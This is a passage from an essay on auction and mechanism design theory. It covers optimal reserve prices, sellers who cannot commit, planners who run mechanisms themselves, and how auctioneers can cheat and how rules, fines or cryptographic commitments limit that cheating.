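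A seller can also raise revenue by finding more bidders. Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2009), in *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, cite a result of Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer that, in auctions with similar bidders, adding one more bidder and dropping the reserve always raises more revenue on average than setting the best reserve. If values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, three bidders and no reserve bring in 1/2 on average, compared with 5/12 from two bidders and the best reserve. A seller who wanted revenue might therefore look for a third bidder, but the auction's rules apply only to the bidders who turn up.

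### When people's values change

Suppose that the painter becomes famous, and the two bidders' values now lie anywhere between 0 and 2. The best reserve is 1, which would earn 5/6, or about 0.833, while the old reserve of 1/2 earns 0.75. Myerson's auction keeps the old reserve, so it fails the test of counterfactual adaptation: its rules stay the same even though the effect of a reserve of 1/2 has changed. Anyone could detect the change from a bid of 1.6, which would have been impossible before. If the painter falls out of fashion instead and nobody values the painting at more than 1/2, the auction never sells it, although a reserve of 1/4 would earn about 0.21.

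Myerson acknowledges the limitation, noting that the seller has to assess the probabilities as well as she can and repeating the usual warning of "garbage-in, garbage-out". In his auction, bidders still do best by being honest when the seller's probabilities are wrong, so her mistake costs her money without distorting the bids.

An optimal auction can also go wrong when the probabilities are right. In another of Myerson's examples, two bidders each value an item at 10 or 100. Both values are 10 a third of the time, both are 100 a third of the time, and otherwise they differ, so each bidder's value is evidence about the other's. The auction combines the sale with a side bet, in which a bidder who reports 10 pays 30 if the other reports 100. If both report 10, one gets 15 in cash and the other gets 5 and the item. If the other bidder is honest, a bidder whose value is 10 breaks even on average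 by reporting it, and one whose value is 100 gains nothing by claiming 10. When both are honest, the seller earns 70 on average, which equals the average of the higher of the two bidders' values.

But it is also an equilibrium for both bidders to always report 10, in which case the seller gives the item away and pays out 20 in every sale. Myerson points this out and describes other optimal auctions in which honest reporting is the only equilibrium. The original auction has no way to switch to one of them, however long the losses continue.

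### Reserve prices at Yahoo

Ostrovsky and Schwarz describe a large experiment in which Yahoo changed its reserve prices, the minimum prices per click for advertisements next to its search results. Yahoo sold these advertisements by auction. For each keyword, advertisers bid for a position and paid, for each click, the bid of the advertiser one position below. Yahoo had raised its reserve price by trial and error from 1 cent in 1998 to 5 cents in 2001 and 10 cents in 2003, and it applied the same reserve price to every keyword.

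For each of 461,648 keywords, the company's staff estimated the distribution of advertisers' values for a click that would best explain the bids. They used it to calculate the price at which a bidder's virtual value would be zero. The median of these theoretical reserve prices was 20 cents, and a tenth of them were 72 cents or more. To be cautious, the company raised or lowered reserve prices only about halfway from 10 cents to the theoretical price. It changed them for 438,632 keywords, chosen at random, and left the other 23,016 at 10 cents. Ostrovsky and Schwarz compared revenue in 30 days of May and June 2008 with 30 days of August.

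The new prices cut the number of advertisements on a page by 0.9 on average. Revenue per keyword rose by nearly 13 per cent relative to the control group, but dropping a single keyword reduced that estimate to about 8 per cent. Searches for some keywords had also risen or fallen sharply over the summer, for example because of the Beijing Olympics. After correcting for this, Ostrovsky and Schwarz put the increase at 2.7 per cent, with large differences between keywords.

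| Keywords | Change in revenue |
|---|---|
| All | +2.7% |
| Theoretical reserve of 20 cents or more | +3.8% |
| Theoretical reserve below 20 cents | −9.2% |
| At least ten searches a day | +3.3% |
| Fewer than ten searches a day | −2.2% |
| Fewer than 5.5 advertisers on average | about +10% |
| 5.5 advertisers or more | about +2.5% |

The last two rows fit the theory, which predicts that a reserve matters most when few people bid. The figures are from 2009, and Ostrovsky and Schwarz revised their estimates before the journal article appeared. The abstract of that article, *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (2023), still reports a substantial increase in revenue. Reserve prices can matter more elsewhere. *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* reports a later experiment at a large publisher, in which revenue was 35 per cent higher than with no reserve.

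Yahoo's staff behaved as Kenton and colleagues would expect of an agent. They estimated the effects of different reserves and chose new ones accordingly. The auctions worked the same way under the new reserves as under the old, including on the keywords where revenue fell.

A company could have software, rather than staff, re-estimate the reserve from each week's bids. If the range of values widened from 0–1 to 0–2, the reserve would then move from 1/2 to 1. Such a rule would go some way towards passing the test of counterfactual adaptation, though only within the model its programmers gave it. For example, it would not detect that a third bidder would raise revenue more than a reserve would. The rule would also change how bidders behave. Ostrovsky and Schwarz note that advertisers have a reason to bid differently if they know their bids will determine future reserves, and the software would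 then underestimate values when bids were low. They suggest basing each advertiser's reserve only on the others' bids, which removes this incentive.

### Keeping a painting that would sell

In all these cases the auction falls short because it does not respond to something. But Myerson's auction also depends on the seller not responding. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, the reserve is 1/2, and the painting is worth 0.45 to Ruth and 0.30 to Sam. Neither bidder meets the reserve, so the seller keeps a painting that is worthless to her.

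The seller now knows that both values are below 1/2. She applies Myerson's formula to the remaining range and finds that the best reserve for a second auction is 1/4. If Ruth and Sam bid honestly, Ruth will pay 0.30. A seller who still wants revenue and is free to act will hold the second auction.

But bidders can work this out before the first auction. If Ruth's value were 0.60 and Sam's 0.30, she could win the first auction for 0.50 and gain 0.10, or wait for the second and win for 0.30, gaining 0.30. By waiting she risks losing the painting to Sam if his value is high, but the risk is often worth taking.

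McAfee and Vincent (1997), in *Sequentially Optimal Auctions*, calculated what happens when everybody reasons this way. In their model the seller can hold a new second-price auction at regular intervals until the item sells. She can commit herself to today's reserve but not to keeping the item off the market afterwards. Waiting costs something, because everyone prefers money and paintings now to the same things later. With two bidders, a year between auctions and an interest rate of 5 per cent, their formulas give these reserves:

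| Auction | Reserve price | Bidders who take part |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.33 | those with values above 0.61 |
| A year later | 0.20 | those with values above 0.37 |
| Two years later | 0.12 | those with values above 0.22 |

Ruth values the painting at 0.45, which is above the first reserve of 0.33, but she doesn't bid. A year later she buys it for 0.20. An immediate auction with no reserve would have brought the seller 0.30.

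The seller earns about 0.342 on average in this equilibrium. She would earn 0.417 if she could commit to never offering the painting again, and 0.333 with no reserve, so being able to offer it again costs her about nine tenths of what the reserve would have added. Starting with Myerson's reserve of 1/2 does not help if bidders know that she will lower it later. Only bidders with values above 0.93 would then take part in the first auction, and she would earn about 0.332, slightly less than with no reserve.

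This matters for the test of correction after failure. When Sam and Tom lied in the VCG auction, someone could have raised the total value by reassigning the licences. In Myerson's auction, the seller could just as easily correct a failure to sell, and doing so would bring in money on the day. But if bidders expect her to correct every such failure, she earns less on average than under Myerson's rule, which corrects none.

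Real sellers often offer unsold goods again. McAfee and Vincent recall that at Christie's wine auctions in Chicago the same rare bottles seemed to come up sale after sale. The United States Forest Service offered unsold tracts of timber again at a reserve 10 per cent lower. McAfee and Vincent calculate that such small reductions would be best for the seller only if there were essentially one bidder, and there were plainly more. They suggest that the Forest Service may have been worried about collusion.

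### Sellers who cannot commit

Ronald Coase described the same difficulty in 1972 for a monopolist selling a durable good. She wants to charge a high price, sell to the buyers who value the good most, and then lower the price for everyone else. But those first buyers will wait if they expect the price to fall. Coase conjectured that if she can change the price often enough, it will drop almost at once to her cost, and she will earn no more than a seller with many competitors.

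In McAfee and Vincent's formulas for a single buyer with a value between 0 and 1, a seller who could commit would charge 1/2 and earn 0.25. If she cannot commit and can make a new offer every year, she starts at about 0.18 and earns 0.09. If she can make one every month, she starts at about 0.06 and earns 0.03. McAfee and Wiseman (2008) cite Nancy Stokey's proof that a monopolist who could fix all her future prices in advance would charge the monopoly price in every period, even though some remaining buyers would pay a lower price.

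Competition between bidders limits the seller's loss, because when Ruth and Sam both want the painting, she can always hold an auction with no reserve and earn 1/3 on average. McAfee and Vincent prove that her revenue approaches that of an auction with no reserve as the time between auctions shrinks.

They consider equilibria in which bidders respond only to the current reserve. With one buyer there are other equilibria, in which the seller keeps her price high because she fears that a single cut will convince the buyer that more will follow. Liu, Mierendorff and colleagues (2019) found in *Auctions with Limited Commitment* that this fear cannot fully support a high reserve when there are several bidders. After a failed auction with a reserve of 1/2, the seller in our example would earn nothing by never lowering the reserve and 1/6 on average by dropping it. With one buyer, she would have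 nothing left if she lost her reputation, but with several bidders she could still earn revenue, so no equilibrium gives her the full 0.417.

Liu and colleagues also show why an immediate auction without a reserve is the best the seller can do with three or more bidders. If she lowers the reserve slowly, she gets a larger share of what the painting is worth, but everybody loses from the delay. In their illustration, when the reserve falls fairly quickly, her gain is proportional to 1/(n(n + 1)) and the loss to (n − 1)/(n + 1)², where n is the number of bidders. With two bidders these are 1/6 and 1/9, so she benefits from the delay, but with three they are 1/12 and 1/8, so she is worse off.

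Ruth and Sam's seller can therefore do a little better than she would with no reserve. By the formulas in the same illustration, she could earn about 0.38 by starting with a reserve of 0.44 and lowering it at the rate at which everyone discounts the future. She keeps to this schedule because, if she departed from it, the bidders would conclude that she had given up on reserves. With a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, Ruth would get the painting for 0.30 after about eight years.

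These models let the seller change the reserve but not the kind of auction. Skreta (2013) lets her try once more with any mechanism if the good doesn't sell. When bidders are symmetric, her best choice is still to run ordinary auctions, with a lower reserve in the second, and her inability to commit still lowers her revenue.

Vartiainen (2013), in *Auction Design Without Commitment*, goes further and lets the seller cancel a sale even after somebody has won. Suppose Ruth and Sam report values of 0.8 and 0.6 in a second-price auction. The seller has now learned that Ruth would pay up to 0.8, so she has reason to put the painting up again at a higher price. Ruth foresees this and will not report 0.8. In an ascending auction, the seller would have learned only that the painting is worth at least 0.6 to Ruth. As in Coase's argument, the seller can't credibly hold out for more than this lowest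 possible value. Vartiainen shows that, without commitment, versions of the ascending auction are the only ones that a seller will carry through. He thinks this may help explain why they are so common on the internet, where an auction site can name a winner but often cannot enforce the sale.

In each of these models, a seller who remains free to act on her goal earns less than Myerson's seller, who gives up that freedom before the bidding starts.

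### Binding oneself

One can reply that giving up one's freedom is a good way to pursue a goal. Someone who has trouble getting up may put the alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom. In the morning she would like to silence it without leaving her bed, but she can't. We would still say that she was pursuing the goal of getting up, and in a sensible way. Similarly, a seller who makes it impossible for herself to lower the reserve is pursuing revenue effectively.

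This reply is right about the seller. When she chooses the rules, she passes the tests that the auction fails. If values had been spread between 0 and 2, she would have chosen a reserve of 1, and if she had learned that the bidders could easily make her reopen the sale, she might have dropped the reserve altogether. But this doesn't show that the auction pursues revenue, just as using an alarm clock to get out of bed doesn't show that the clock has that goal. The clock is useful on the far side of the room because its owner can't bargain with it in the morning. If the auction itself looked for the most profitable thing to do with an unsold painting, it would hold a second sale, and the seller would have to find some way to bind it.

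A harder case is an auction house that sells a similar painting every week and never offers an unsold one again. When Ruth and Sam fail to meet the reserve, the owner might explain that offering the painting again would bring in some money this week but teach her customers to wait. A surprise second auction with a reserve of 1/4 would earn 5/24 on average, while a reserve that bidders believe in earns an extra 1/12 in each later sale. Ignoring interest, three later sales more than make up for the revenue she gives up. She keeps the painting because she is pursuing revenue, so keeping an unsold painting is not by itself a sign that nobody is pursuing revenue.

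The owner's firmness depends on its effects, so in other circumstances she would depart from the rules. If she were about to retire and her customers didn't know it, she would sell the painting to Ruth. She would also sell it if she discovered that her customers paid no attention to what happened to unsold paintings. A clerk who was only following Myerson's rules would put the painting back in storage in both cases.

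A seller who has only one painting and has committed herself to the auction's rules stops pursuing revenue when the bidding begins. If Ruth offers her 0.40 the next day, the seller would like to accept but can't. The clerk has no stake in the outcome, which is even an advantage. Vartiainen argues that sellers use intermediaries because they need help keeping to their own rules, and that one reason to trust an intermediary is that he doesn't own the item and so has little to gain from a higher price.

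## What changes when whoever runs the mechanism can act on the goal?

Implementation theorists usually assume an operator as disinterested as Vartiainen's intermediary. In *The Theory of Implementation When the Planner Is a Player*, Baliga, Corchón and Sjöström (1997) remark that once the planner has chosen a mechanism, a machine or "a mindless servant" could run it. They then let the planner choose the outcome herself. She wants the right outcome, infers what she can about the state from the participants' messages, and chooses whatever she thinks best. The participants and their preferences stay the same, so we can compare what the servant and the planner achieve.

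### A planner who reads the messages

At least three participants know the state, while the planner knows only how likely each state is. The participants send her messages at the same time. The messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff or commit anyone to anything. She reads them, revises her probabilities and chooses an outcome.

Her goal is part of the model. The number U(a, θ) measures how much she values outcome a in state θ, and the social choice rule F lists her favourites, so F(θ) contains every outcome for which U(a, θ) is highest. When she is unsure of the state and gives each θ the probability r(θ), she chooses the outcome with the highest average value,

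Σ r(θ) · U(a, θ), added up over all the states.

In equilibrium, no participant can gain by sending a different message, given how the planner will react. The planner knows which messages the participants send in each state and draws the right conclusions about the state from the messages she receives. If she receives a message that nobody sends in equilibrium, she may hold any belief about the state, but her choice must be best for her under that belief.

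Suppose such a planner runs the energy authority, which wanted oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. The right source is worth 10 to her, coal is worth 3 in either state, and anything else is worth 0. She thinks state 1 has a probability of 0.6. Besides Alice and Bob, a third consumer, Carol, knows the state but doesn't mind which source they get.

Alice and Bob's table worked because they got coal or nuclear power when their choices conflicted. This planner would never choose either, because oil or gas is always worth more to her. If she gives state 1 probability r, oil is worth 10r to her on average and gas 10(1 − r), so at least one of them is worth 5 or more. Alice and Bob know this, so the threat of coal has no effect on them.

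She can still get the right source if all three consumers announce the true state. She can then follow the majority, and nobody can change the result by lying alone. Baliga and colleagues point out that an honest equilibrium like this always exists with three or more participants. As with the firm that asked its workers whether they were fit, the problem is the other equilibria.

### Babbling and objections

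Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol say "state 1" whatever the state. The planner learns nothing and chooses oil, which is worth 6 to her on average, against 4 for gas and 3 for coal. If she treats every other message as equally uninformative, nobody can gain by saying anything else. Economists call this a *babbling* equilibrium, and Baliga and colleagues show that there is always one. If we count every equilibrium, the planner can therefore implement her rule only if some single outcome is right in every state, in which case she doesn't need their messages.

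They argue that some equilibria should not count, because a participant might send an unexpected message that the planner ought to believe. An *objection* is a message that nobody sends in equilibrium and that claims a particular state is the true one. Following earlier work by Joseph Farrell, they treat an objection as credible if the speaker would gain from being believed when the claim is true and would not gain when it is false. They discard any equilibrium to which somebody could make a credible objection.

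In state 2, someone would have to tell the planner, "It is state 2, so choose gas." Alice would say this in either state, because she prefers gas to oil in both. Bob prefers oil in both states, and Carol doesn't care. Nobody can credibly object, so the planner keeps choosing oil, which is wrong 40 per cent of the time.

The result changes if the planner dislikes coal less, because whether she learns the state depends on what she would choose without knowing it. Suppose coal is worth 7 to her in either state. If she learns nothing, she now chooses coal. In state 1 Alice can say, "It is state 1, so choose oil. In state 2 I would rather have coal than oil, so I wouldn't be asking." This is true, and the planner should believe it. Babbling is no longer an equilibrium that counts, and in every equilibrium that remains the messages reveal the state.

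Whether a participant's request convinces the planner can also depend on what others have told her. In another of their examples there are three states, α, β and γ, and a participant who knows that the state is β wants the planner to choose outcome b. He would not want b in α, but in γ he would want it more than anything else. His request is convincing if the other participants' messages have already ruled out γ, but not if they have told her nothing, since the state might then be γ.

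### Goals that only one of them can reach

Baliga and colleagues use two examples from trade to compare the planner with fixed rules. Two people exchange two goods, and the planner wants the allocation that a competitive market would produce in the true state, which is either θ′ or θ″. If she learns nothing about the state, she chooses a compromise between the two market allocations.

In the example where the planner fails, one trader prefers the θ′ allocation to the compromise in both states, so when he asks for it she has no reason to believe that the state is θ′. The other trader does not want to ask for it. The same problem arises in θ″ with the traders' roles reversed, so she is left with the compromise.

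A servant following Maskin's mechanism would do better. If everyone announced θ″ when the state was θ′, he would deliver the θ″ allocation unless somebody dissented. The first trader could then ask for a third allocation, which that trader prefers to the θ″ allocation in θ′ but not in θ″. The servant would grant the request because the rules require it. The planner would grant it only if she could think that allocation best under some belief, and she isn't trying to reach it. She also knows that the traders say "θ″" in every state, so she would not deliver the θ″ allocation even if nobody dissented.

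The opposite case depends on this last point. Now, if a trader prefers some allocation to the θ′ allocation in state θ″, he also prefers it in state θ′. The market rule is therefore not monotonic, and no mechanism implements it. If everyone announced θ′ in θ″, the servant would have to deliver the θ′ allocation, and nobody could reveal the lie by dissenting. But the planner ignores an announcement she would have heard in any state and chooses the compromise. One trader prefers the θ″ allocation to the compromise in θ″ but prefers the compromise in θ′, so she can believe him when he objects.

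Maskin's changed energy example is similar. No mechanism could give the authority oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2, because Alice never had a reason to act on how she ranked her two worst options, coal and nuclear power. That ranking matters if the authority values coal at 7 and chooses coal when it learns nothing. In state 2, Alice then has a reason to say she prefers nuclear power, and her claim is credible because in state 1 she prefers coal.

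| What the authority wants | Value of coal to the planner | Servant with fixed rules | Planner who decides for herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil in state 1, gas in state 2 | 7 | succeeds | succeeds |
| Oil in state 1, gas in state 2 | 3 | succeeds | fails |
| Oil in state 1, nuclear in state 2 | 7 | fails | succeeds |
| Oil in state 1, nuclear in state 2 | 3 | fails | fails |

The servant will carry out a threat that serves nobody's purpose, and such threats often keep participants honest. The planner won't, but she can interpret the same message differently depending on how people are behaving. If Alice, Bob and Carol always said "state 2" in state 1 and "state 1" in state 2, she would know it and choose correctly, while the servant would act as if their reports were true.

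Raising the value of coal helped the planner, but changing a planner's preferences does not always let her match the servant. Baliga and colleagues construct a monotonic function for which every planner whose favourites match the function fails, however she ranks the other outcomes.

In the second row of the table, the planner would do best to hire the servant. She would get 10 every time instead of 6 on average, because he would do things she would refuse to do. Baliga and colleagues also suggest a weaker commitment, a "constitution" that only limits which outcomes she may choose.

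### A keeper without beliefs

Chakravorty, Corchón and Wilkie imagined a third kind of operator, besides the servant and the planner. Baliga and colleagues describe this *keeper* as benevolent but mindless. She is not allowed to work out the participants' strategies or infer anything from their messages, so she never learns the state. But she must respect the spirit of the mechanism, and she chooses only outcomes that the social choice rule selects in at least one state.

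A keeper could not run Alice and Bob's table, because it includes coal and nuclear power, which the authority does not want in any state. She could offer only oil and gas, and that would not implement the function, because Alice and Bob each rank those two the same way in both states.

The keeper therefore lacks both the servant's threats and the planner's ability to learn. She is a useful case for thinking about pursuit because the goal constrains her by ruling out coal, but nothing she does depends on whether oil or gas would be right today.

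### Taking part under fixed rules

The planner can have both threats and knowledge if she commits to the rules and then plays by them herself. In *Interactive Implementation*, Baliga and Sjöström (1999) give her a message to send at the same time as everyone else. Each participant announces a state, an outcome and a whole number. The planner announces a number too, along with a description of how she thinks the participants behave: which message each of them sends in each state. Roughly, the rules are these:

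- If the planner reports that everyone is honest, and all the participants announce the same state, they get the outcome she wants in that state.
- If she reports that everyone is honest and exactly one participant dissents, he can get the outcome he asks for only if it belongs to a limited set, much as in Maskin's mechanism.
- In other cases, the highest number usually decides. If it is the planner's, the operator uses her description to find the states that fit the messages, and picks what she would want if she knew only that. If it is a participant's, he gets whatever he asks for.

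If everyone consistently lies, the planner describes the lie, names a high number and gets the right outcome. If everyone babbles, she describes the babbling and gets her compromise. But then any participant could name a higher number and get his favourite outcome, so babbling is usually not an equilibrium. It can survive only if she has no reason to describe it, because her compromise is already the right outcome for the state that everyone announces.

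This allows her to reach goals that the participants' choices could never reveal. A *utilitarian* planner wants the highest total of everyone's utility. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol share a sack of grain in shares x, y and z, and the total is

k√x + √y + √z,

where k is 1, 2 or 3 depending on the state. A higher k means that Alice gets more out of every handful. It changes how much she ought to receive, but it changes none of her choices, even between lotteries, because she wants more grain in every state. So no mechanism in which only the participants send messages can implement the utilitarian rule.

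The best share for Alice is k²/(k² + 2), which is 1/3, 2/3 or about 0.82 when k is 1, 2 or 3. If the three states are equally likely and the planner learns nothing, she uses the average k, which is 2, and gives Alice 2/3, the right share when k is 2. Everyone can therefore announce k = 2 in every state, because the planner does equally well whether she reports them as honest or as babbling. But if k = 1 has probability 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, the average is 1.75 and she gives Alice about 0.60, which is right in no state. She will then report the babbling, so it is not an equilibrium.

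Baliga and Sjöström prove that a utilitarian planner succeeds for almost all probabilities if the ideal outcome always gives everyone some of every good. An egalitarian planner, who wants to raise the lowest utility, generally fails because her best compromise is often also the ideal outcome in some state.

The planner contributes knowledge of how people are actually playing, which no designer could write into the rules because there is no play until the rules exist. Baliga and Sjöström answer the objection that a real planner would not know the participants' strategies by arguing that theorists assume every other player knows them and have no good reason to exempt her. This is a fair reply to another theorist, but it doesn't show that any real player has this knowledge. In the Barcelona experiment on Maskin's mechanism, most of the successful rounds did not come from an equilibrium, so a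 planner who assumed that the students were playing one would often have misread them.

Baliga and Sjöström suggest that a judge can play the planner's part. The parties to a contract may have wanted the outcome to depend on what one of them had already spent. By the time they reach court, that spending no longer affects what either of them wants, so a mechanism that relies on the parties alone cannot take it into account, but a judge who cares about fairness can. Baliga and Sjöström cite Richard Posner's idea that judges enjoy following the law somewhat as a theatre audience enjoys siding with the hero.

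### An auctioneer who bends the rules

An auctioneer may want something that her customers don't. Suppose Ruth bids 10 and Sam bids 7 in a sealed second-price auction. The auctioneer tells Ruth that the second-highest bid was 9.99 and keeps the extra 2.99. Neither bidder can detect the lie, because Ruth can't see Sam's bid and Sam knows only that he lost.

A stamp dealer in Connecticut admitted that he had charged a trusting elderly customer the customer's full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, repeat his story and ask which auctions a profit-seeking auctioneer would run honestly. They assume that she talks to each bidder privately and that each bidder sees only his own conversation with her, whether he won, and what he paid. A deviation from the rules is safe if everything each bidder sees has an "innocent explanation",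 meaning it could have happened under the rules for some values of the other bidders. An auction is *credible* if no safe deviation earns her more on average.

A second-price auction is not credible, because the auctioneer could charge Ruth 9.99 and she could not tell whether Sam had really bid that much. A first-price auction is credible, because Ruth knows she should pay her own bid. An earlier presentation, Akbarpour and Li's *Credible Mechanisms* (2018), describes a bidder who sues and wins after the auctioneer works out her value from her first-price bid and demands nearly that much instead.

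Their main result concerns auctions that maximise average revenue, in which only the winner pays and the bidders have similar, independent values for which Myerson's problem is regular. Such an auction can have any two of these properties but not all three:

| | Everyone bids just once | Honesty is a dominant strategy | The auctioneer prefers to follow the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
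| First-price | yes | no | yes |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes |

Each format in the table uses the optimal reserve price and, under some technical conditions, is the only kind of auction with its two properties.

An auctioneer running an ascending auction by telephone can earn more by being honest, even though she could invent rival bids. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, the reserve is 1/2, and Sam drops out at 0.6, leaving only Ruth. If the auctioneer stops, she gets 0.6. If she pretends that somebody is still bidding and asks Ruth for 0.7, Ruth, whose value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.6 and 1, will agree with probability 3/4. That brings in 0.525 on average, which is less than the 0.6 she gets by stopping.

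In the general proof, each bidder in an ascending auction still does best by staying in until the price reaches his value, whatever the auctioneer secretly does. If a secret deviation earned her more, she could have announced it openly as the rules of a different auction, and that auction would earn more than the best possible one, which is a contradiction. The proof fails if the reserve is too low. With no reserve, the auctioneer would invent bids up to 1/2 and collect what she would have earned with the best reserve.

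In the second-price auction, the auctioneer learns the most Ruth would pay before setting the price. In the ascending auction, she learns only as much as she needs to choose the winner and set the price. The revelation principle assumes that the operator will not misuse the bidders' reports. Akbarpour and Li's auctioneer will misuse them, so a theorist who considered only direct mechanisms would miss good auctions.

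Their conclusions also depend on their assumptions. Cheating is harder if bidders compare notes afterwards. They also assume that the auctioneer ends the sale when she has promised to, so unlike the seller in McAfee and Vincent's model, she cannot put an unsold painting up again.

### Sellers in the laboratory

*Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (Dianat and Freer, 2023) tested whether people cheat as much as this theory predicts, using 285 participants at the University of East Anglia. In each of ten rounds, two buyers drew private values between 0 and 100 and bid for an imaginary item. A third participant was the seller and received the price. The groups were anonymous and changed every round, so sellers could not build a reputation.

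Some participants played a first-price auction and others a second-price auction, with the computer enforcing the rules in both. A third group played a second-price auction in which the seller saw the bids and could sell to either buyer at any price up to that buyer's bid. Everyone knew the rules and that the seller could break them. A seller who wanted only money would charge the winner's full bid, and buyers who expected this would bid half their values, as in a first-price auction.

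| | Predicted bid, as a share of value | Estimated bid, as a share of value | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, rules enforced | 0.50 | 0.74 | 50 |
| Second-price, seller free to cheat | 0.50 | 0.83 | 53 |
| Second-price, rules enforced | 1.00 | 1.01 | 36 |

Sellers who could cheat usually did, but not as much as they could have. Of the 48, three never overcharged, 22 sometimes did and 23 always did, though only six took the winner's full bid every time. On average they took 60 per cent of the gap between the winner's bid and the second bid. In a fifth of the auctions they charged exactly the second bid, as the rules required. Buyers seem to have expected some overcharging, since they bid more than in the first-price auction and less than when the computer enforced the rules.

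The sellers seem to have held back because they disliked breaking rules, rather than out of kindness to the buyers. Dianat and Freer ran another 72 participants through the same game, but told them only what the seller could do and left out the rules she was supposed to follow. Sellers took 27 percentage points more of the gap, and buyers bid 0.75 of their values, almost as in the first-price auction. Kindness should have restrained sellers equally in both versions. This was a small game for modest sums, and a dealer who can overcharge every week might become less reluctant to break the rules.

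### Bids that the auctioneer cannot read

A designer who doesn't want to rely on the auctioneer's honesty can use cryptography. In *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, Ferreira and Weinberg (2020) have bidders send their bids in a coded form that nobody can read and the sender can't change later. The bidders reveal their bids only after the auctioneer has passed all the coded bids to all the bidders, so she can no longer invent a bid of 9.99 after seeing Ruth's 10.

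But the auctioneer can invent bidders. Suppose there is one real bidder, whose value is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the reserve is 1. An honest auctioneer earns 1, but a dishonest one can also enter a coded bid of 2 under a false name. If the real bid turns out to be 2, she reveals the false one and the price is 2. If the real bid is 1, she keeps the false one hidden, as if that bidder had lost his connection, and the price is 1, so she earns 1.5 on average.

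Ferreira and Weinberg therefore fine anyone who doesn't reveal a bid, and pay the fine to the winner. With a fine of 1, the auctioneer still gets 2 half the time, but hiding the false bid now leaves her with nothing, so she averages 1, which is no more than she would get by being honest.

How well this works in general depends on how values are spread. If a bidder's virtual value always rises at least as fast as the value itself, a fine equal to the best reserve price is enough. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, that fine is 1/2. But if the probability that a value exceeds x is 1/x, however large x is, no fine is enough. The auctioneer can enter ten false bids, each vastly higher than the last, and earn at least 9.8 on average instead of 1. If the real bid reaches the lowest false bid, she hides any false bids that exceed the real one. Otherwise, she reveals them all and the item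 goes unsold. She seldom pays a fine because the real bid seldom reaches even the lowest false bid.

The repaired auction is still not credible by Akbarpour and Li's definition, because an auctioneer with unlimited computing power could break the code. Ferreira and Weinberg assume only that nobody has such power. Their auction takes two rounds, which matters to websites that sell advertising in the milliseconds before a page loads. Some large advertising exchanges had already switched from second-price to first-price auctions because buyers wanted to check what they paid.

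### Is this difference a difference in pursuit?

The planner passes the test of representation because the model includes both what she wants and how likely she thinks each state is. She also passes the test of counterfactual adaptation. If she knew that a supplier had mixed up the order forms, so that each brought the other fuel, she would order gas in state 1 to get oil, while the servant would fill in the forms as before. The model is less informative about correction after failure because it ends with her choice, so a planner who always chooses oil is wrong four times in ten and never finds out.

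However, Baliga and colleagues assume these abilities, which doesn't show that anyone has them. In any single equilibrium, the planner's strategy is a function from messages to outcomes, just as an outcome function is, so someone who watched only that equilibrium could not tell her from a servant who had a copy of her strategy. Pettit faced the same difficulty with his two robots, and the answer is similar. If the participants began to use their messages differently, the planner would change her strategy, while the servant would keep his copy.

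This distinction makes a practical difference, as the table for the energy authority shows. With coal worth 3, the authority gets the right source every time from the servant but may get it only 60 per cent of the time from the planner, although the planner has the goal and the servant doesn't. We therefore can't infer whether a mechanism's operator pursues the goal from whether the mechanism succeeds.

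In an ascending auction with the best reserve price, Akbarpour and Li's auctioneer behaves just like a clerk who doesn't care about money. She wants revenue, but following the rules is the best way to get it. If someone removes the reserve, she invents bids, while the clerk sells the painting for 0.2. So an operator who has never broken a rule may still be pursuing a goal, and we would have to change the rules to see it.

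When the planner takes part under fixed rules, she and the mechanism together adapt to how people behave, much as the thermostat and its designers do, except that she acts while the mechanism is running and the designers act before the thermostat runs. But the operator handles her message like any other. If she left a recording of last week's announcement in her place, the rules would apply to it in the same way, but nothing would adapt to the participants anymore.

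### Who guards the guardians?

Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, takes its title from a question by the Roman poet Juvenal. Hurwicz pointed out that economists' conclusions about markets, taxes and social insurance all depend on someone enforcing contracts, preventing collusion and collecting what people owe. Until recently, he said, economists had focused much more on the information a mechanism needs than on its enforcement. He concluded that if enforcement is impossible or costs too much, even the most attractive mechanism remains a utopia.

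Hurwicz called the problem of enforcement "implementation", which is confusing because the usual definition takes enforcement for granted. He treated the enforcers as players in a larger game, with preferences of their own. Myerson's *Fundamental theory of institutions* (2009) reviews this theory and proposes an alternative, in which people keep to a set of strategies because nobody who expects the others to stay within it has a reason to leave. There may be several such sets, and which one a society settles on can depend on what people regard as the obvious way to behave.

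A rule stays fixed only while somebody has a reason to follow it or to make others follow it. The auctioneer in an ascending auction has a reason because she profits from honesty. Ferreira and Weinberg use fines to give her one, though someone must then collect the fines. Posner's judge enjoys upholding the law. None of these people needs to share the aim the rules were meant to serve. In a fifth of the auctions in East Anglia, a seller who could have charged more took the second-highest bid. She gave up revenue without improving efficiency, since the same buyer would have got the item at either price, so apparently she wanted to keep to the rules.

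## Can a goal be read off the rules themselves?

Dianat and Freer found out what their sellers wanted by giving them a chance to cheat. We can't test a set of rules this way, but we can look for a quantity that its outcomes always maximise. This is easy in a VCG auction, because the auctioneer's instructions include the quantity to maximise. Other rules contain no such instruction but still produce the outcomes that someone maximising a certain quantity would choose. Such a rule is an *as-if maximiser* of that quantity, and one might call the quantity its goal.

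### Every rule maximises something

Take any social choice function f, however strange, and define

u(x, θ) = 1 if x = f(θ), and 0 otherwise.

In every state, the social choice function f selects the outcome for which the utility u is highest, so f maximises u. For example, an auctioneer who always gives the painting to the bidder with the shortest name maximises a utility that is 1 when that bidder has the painting and 0 when anyone else does.

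Any mechanism that has at least one equilibrium in every state also implements some social choice rule, namely the rule that lists its equilibrium outcomes in each state. For example, the energy authority's failed scheme implements the rule "toss a coin between oil and gas."

We learn nothing new about the mechanism from either fact, because we wrote u by copying f, much as Dennett chose the lectern's desires to fit the fact that it stayed where it was. A goal is informative only if it is more than a copy of the behaviour.

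### Leaving out the system's own actions

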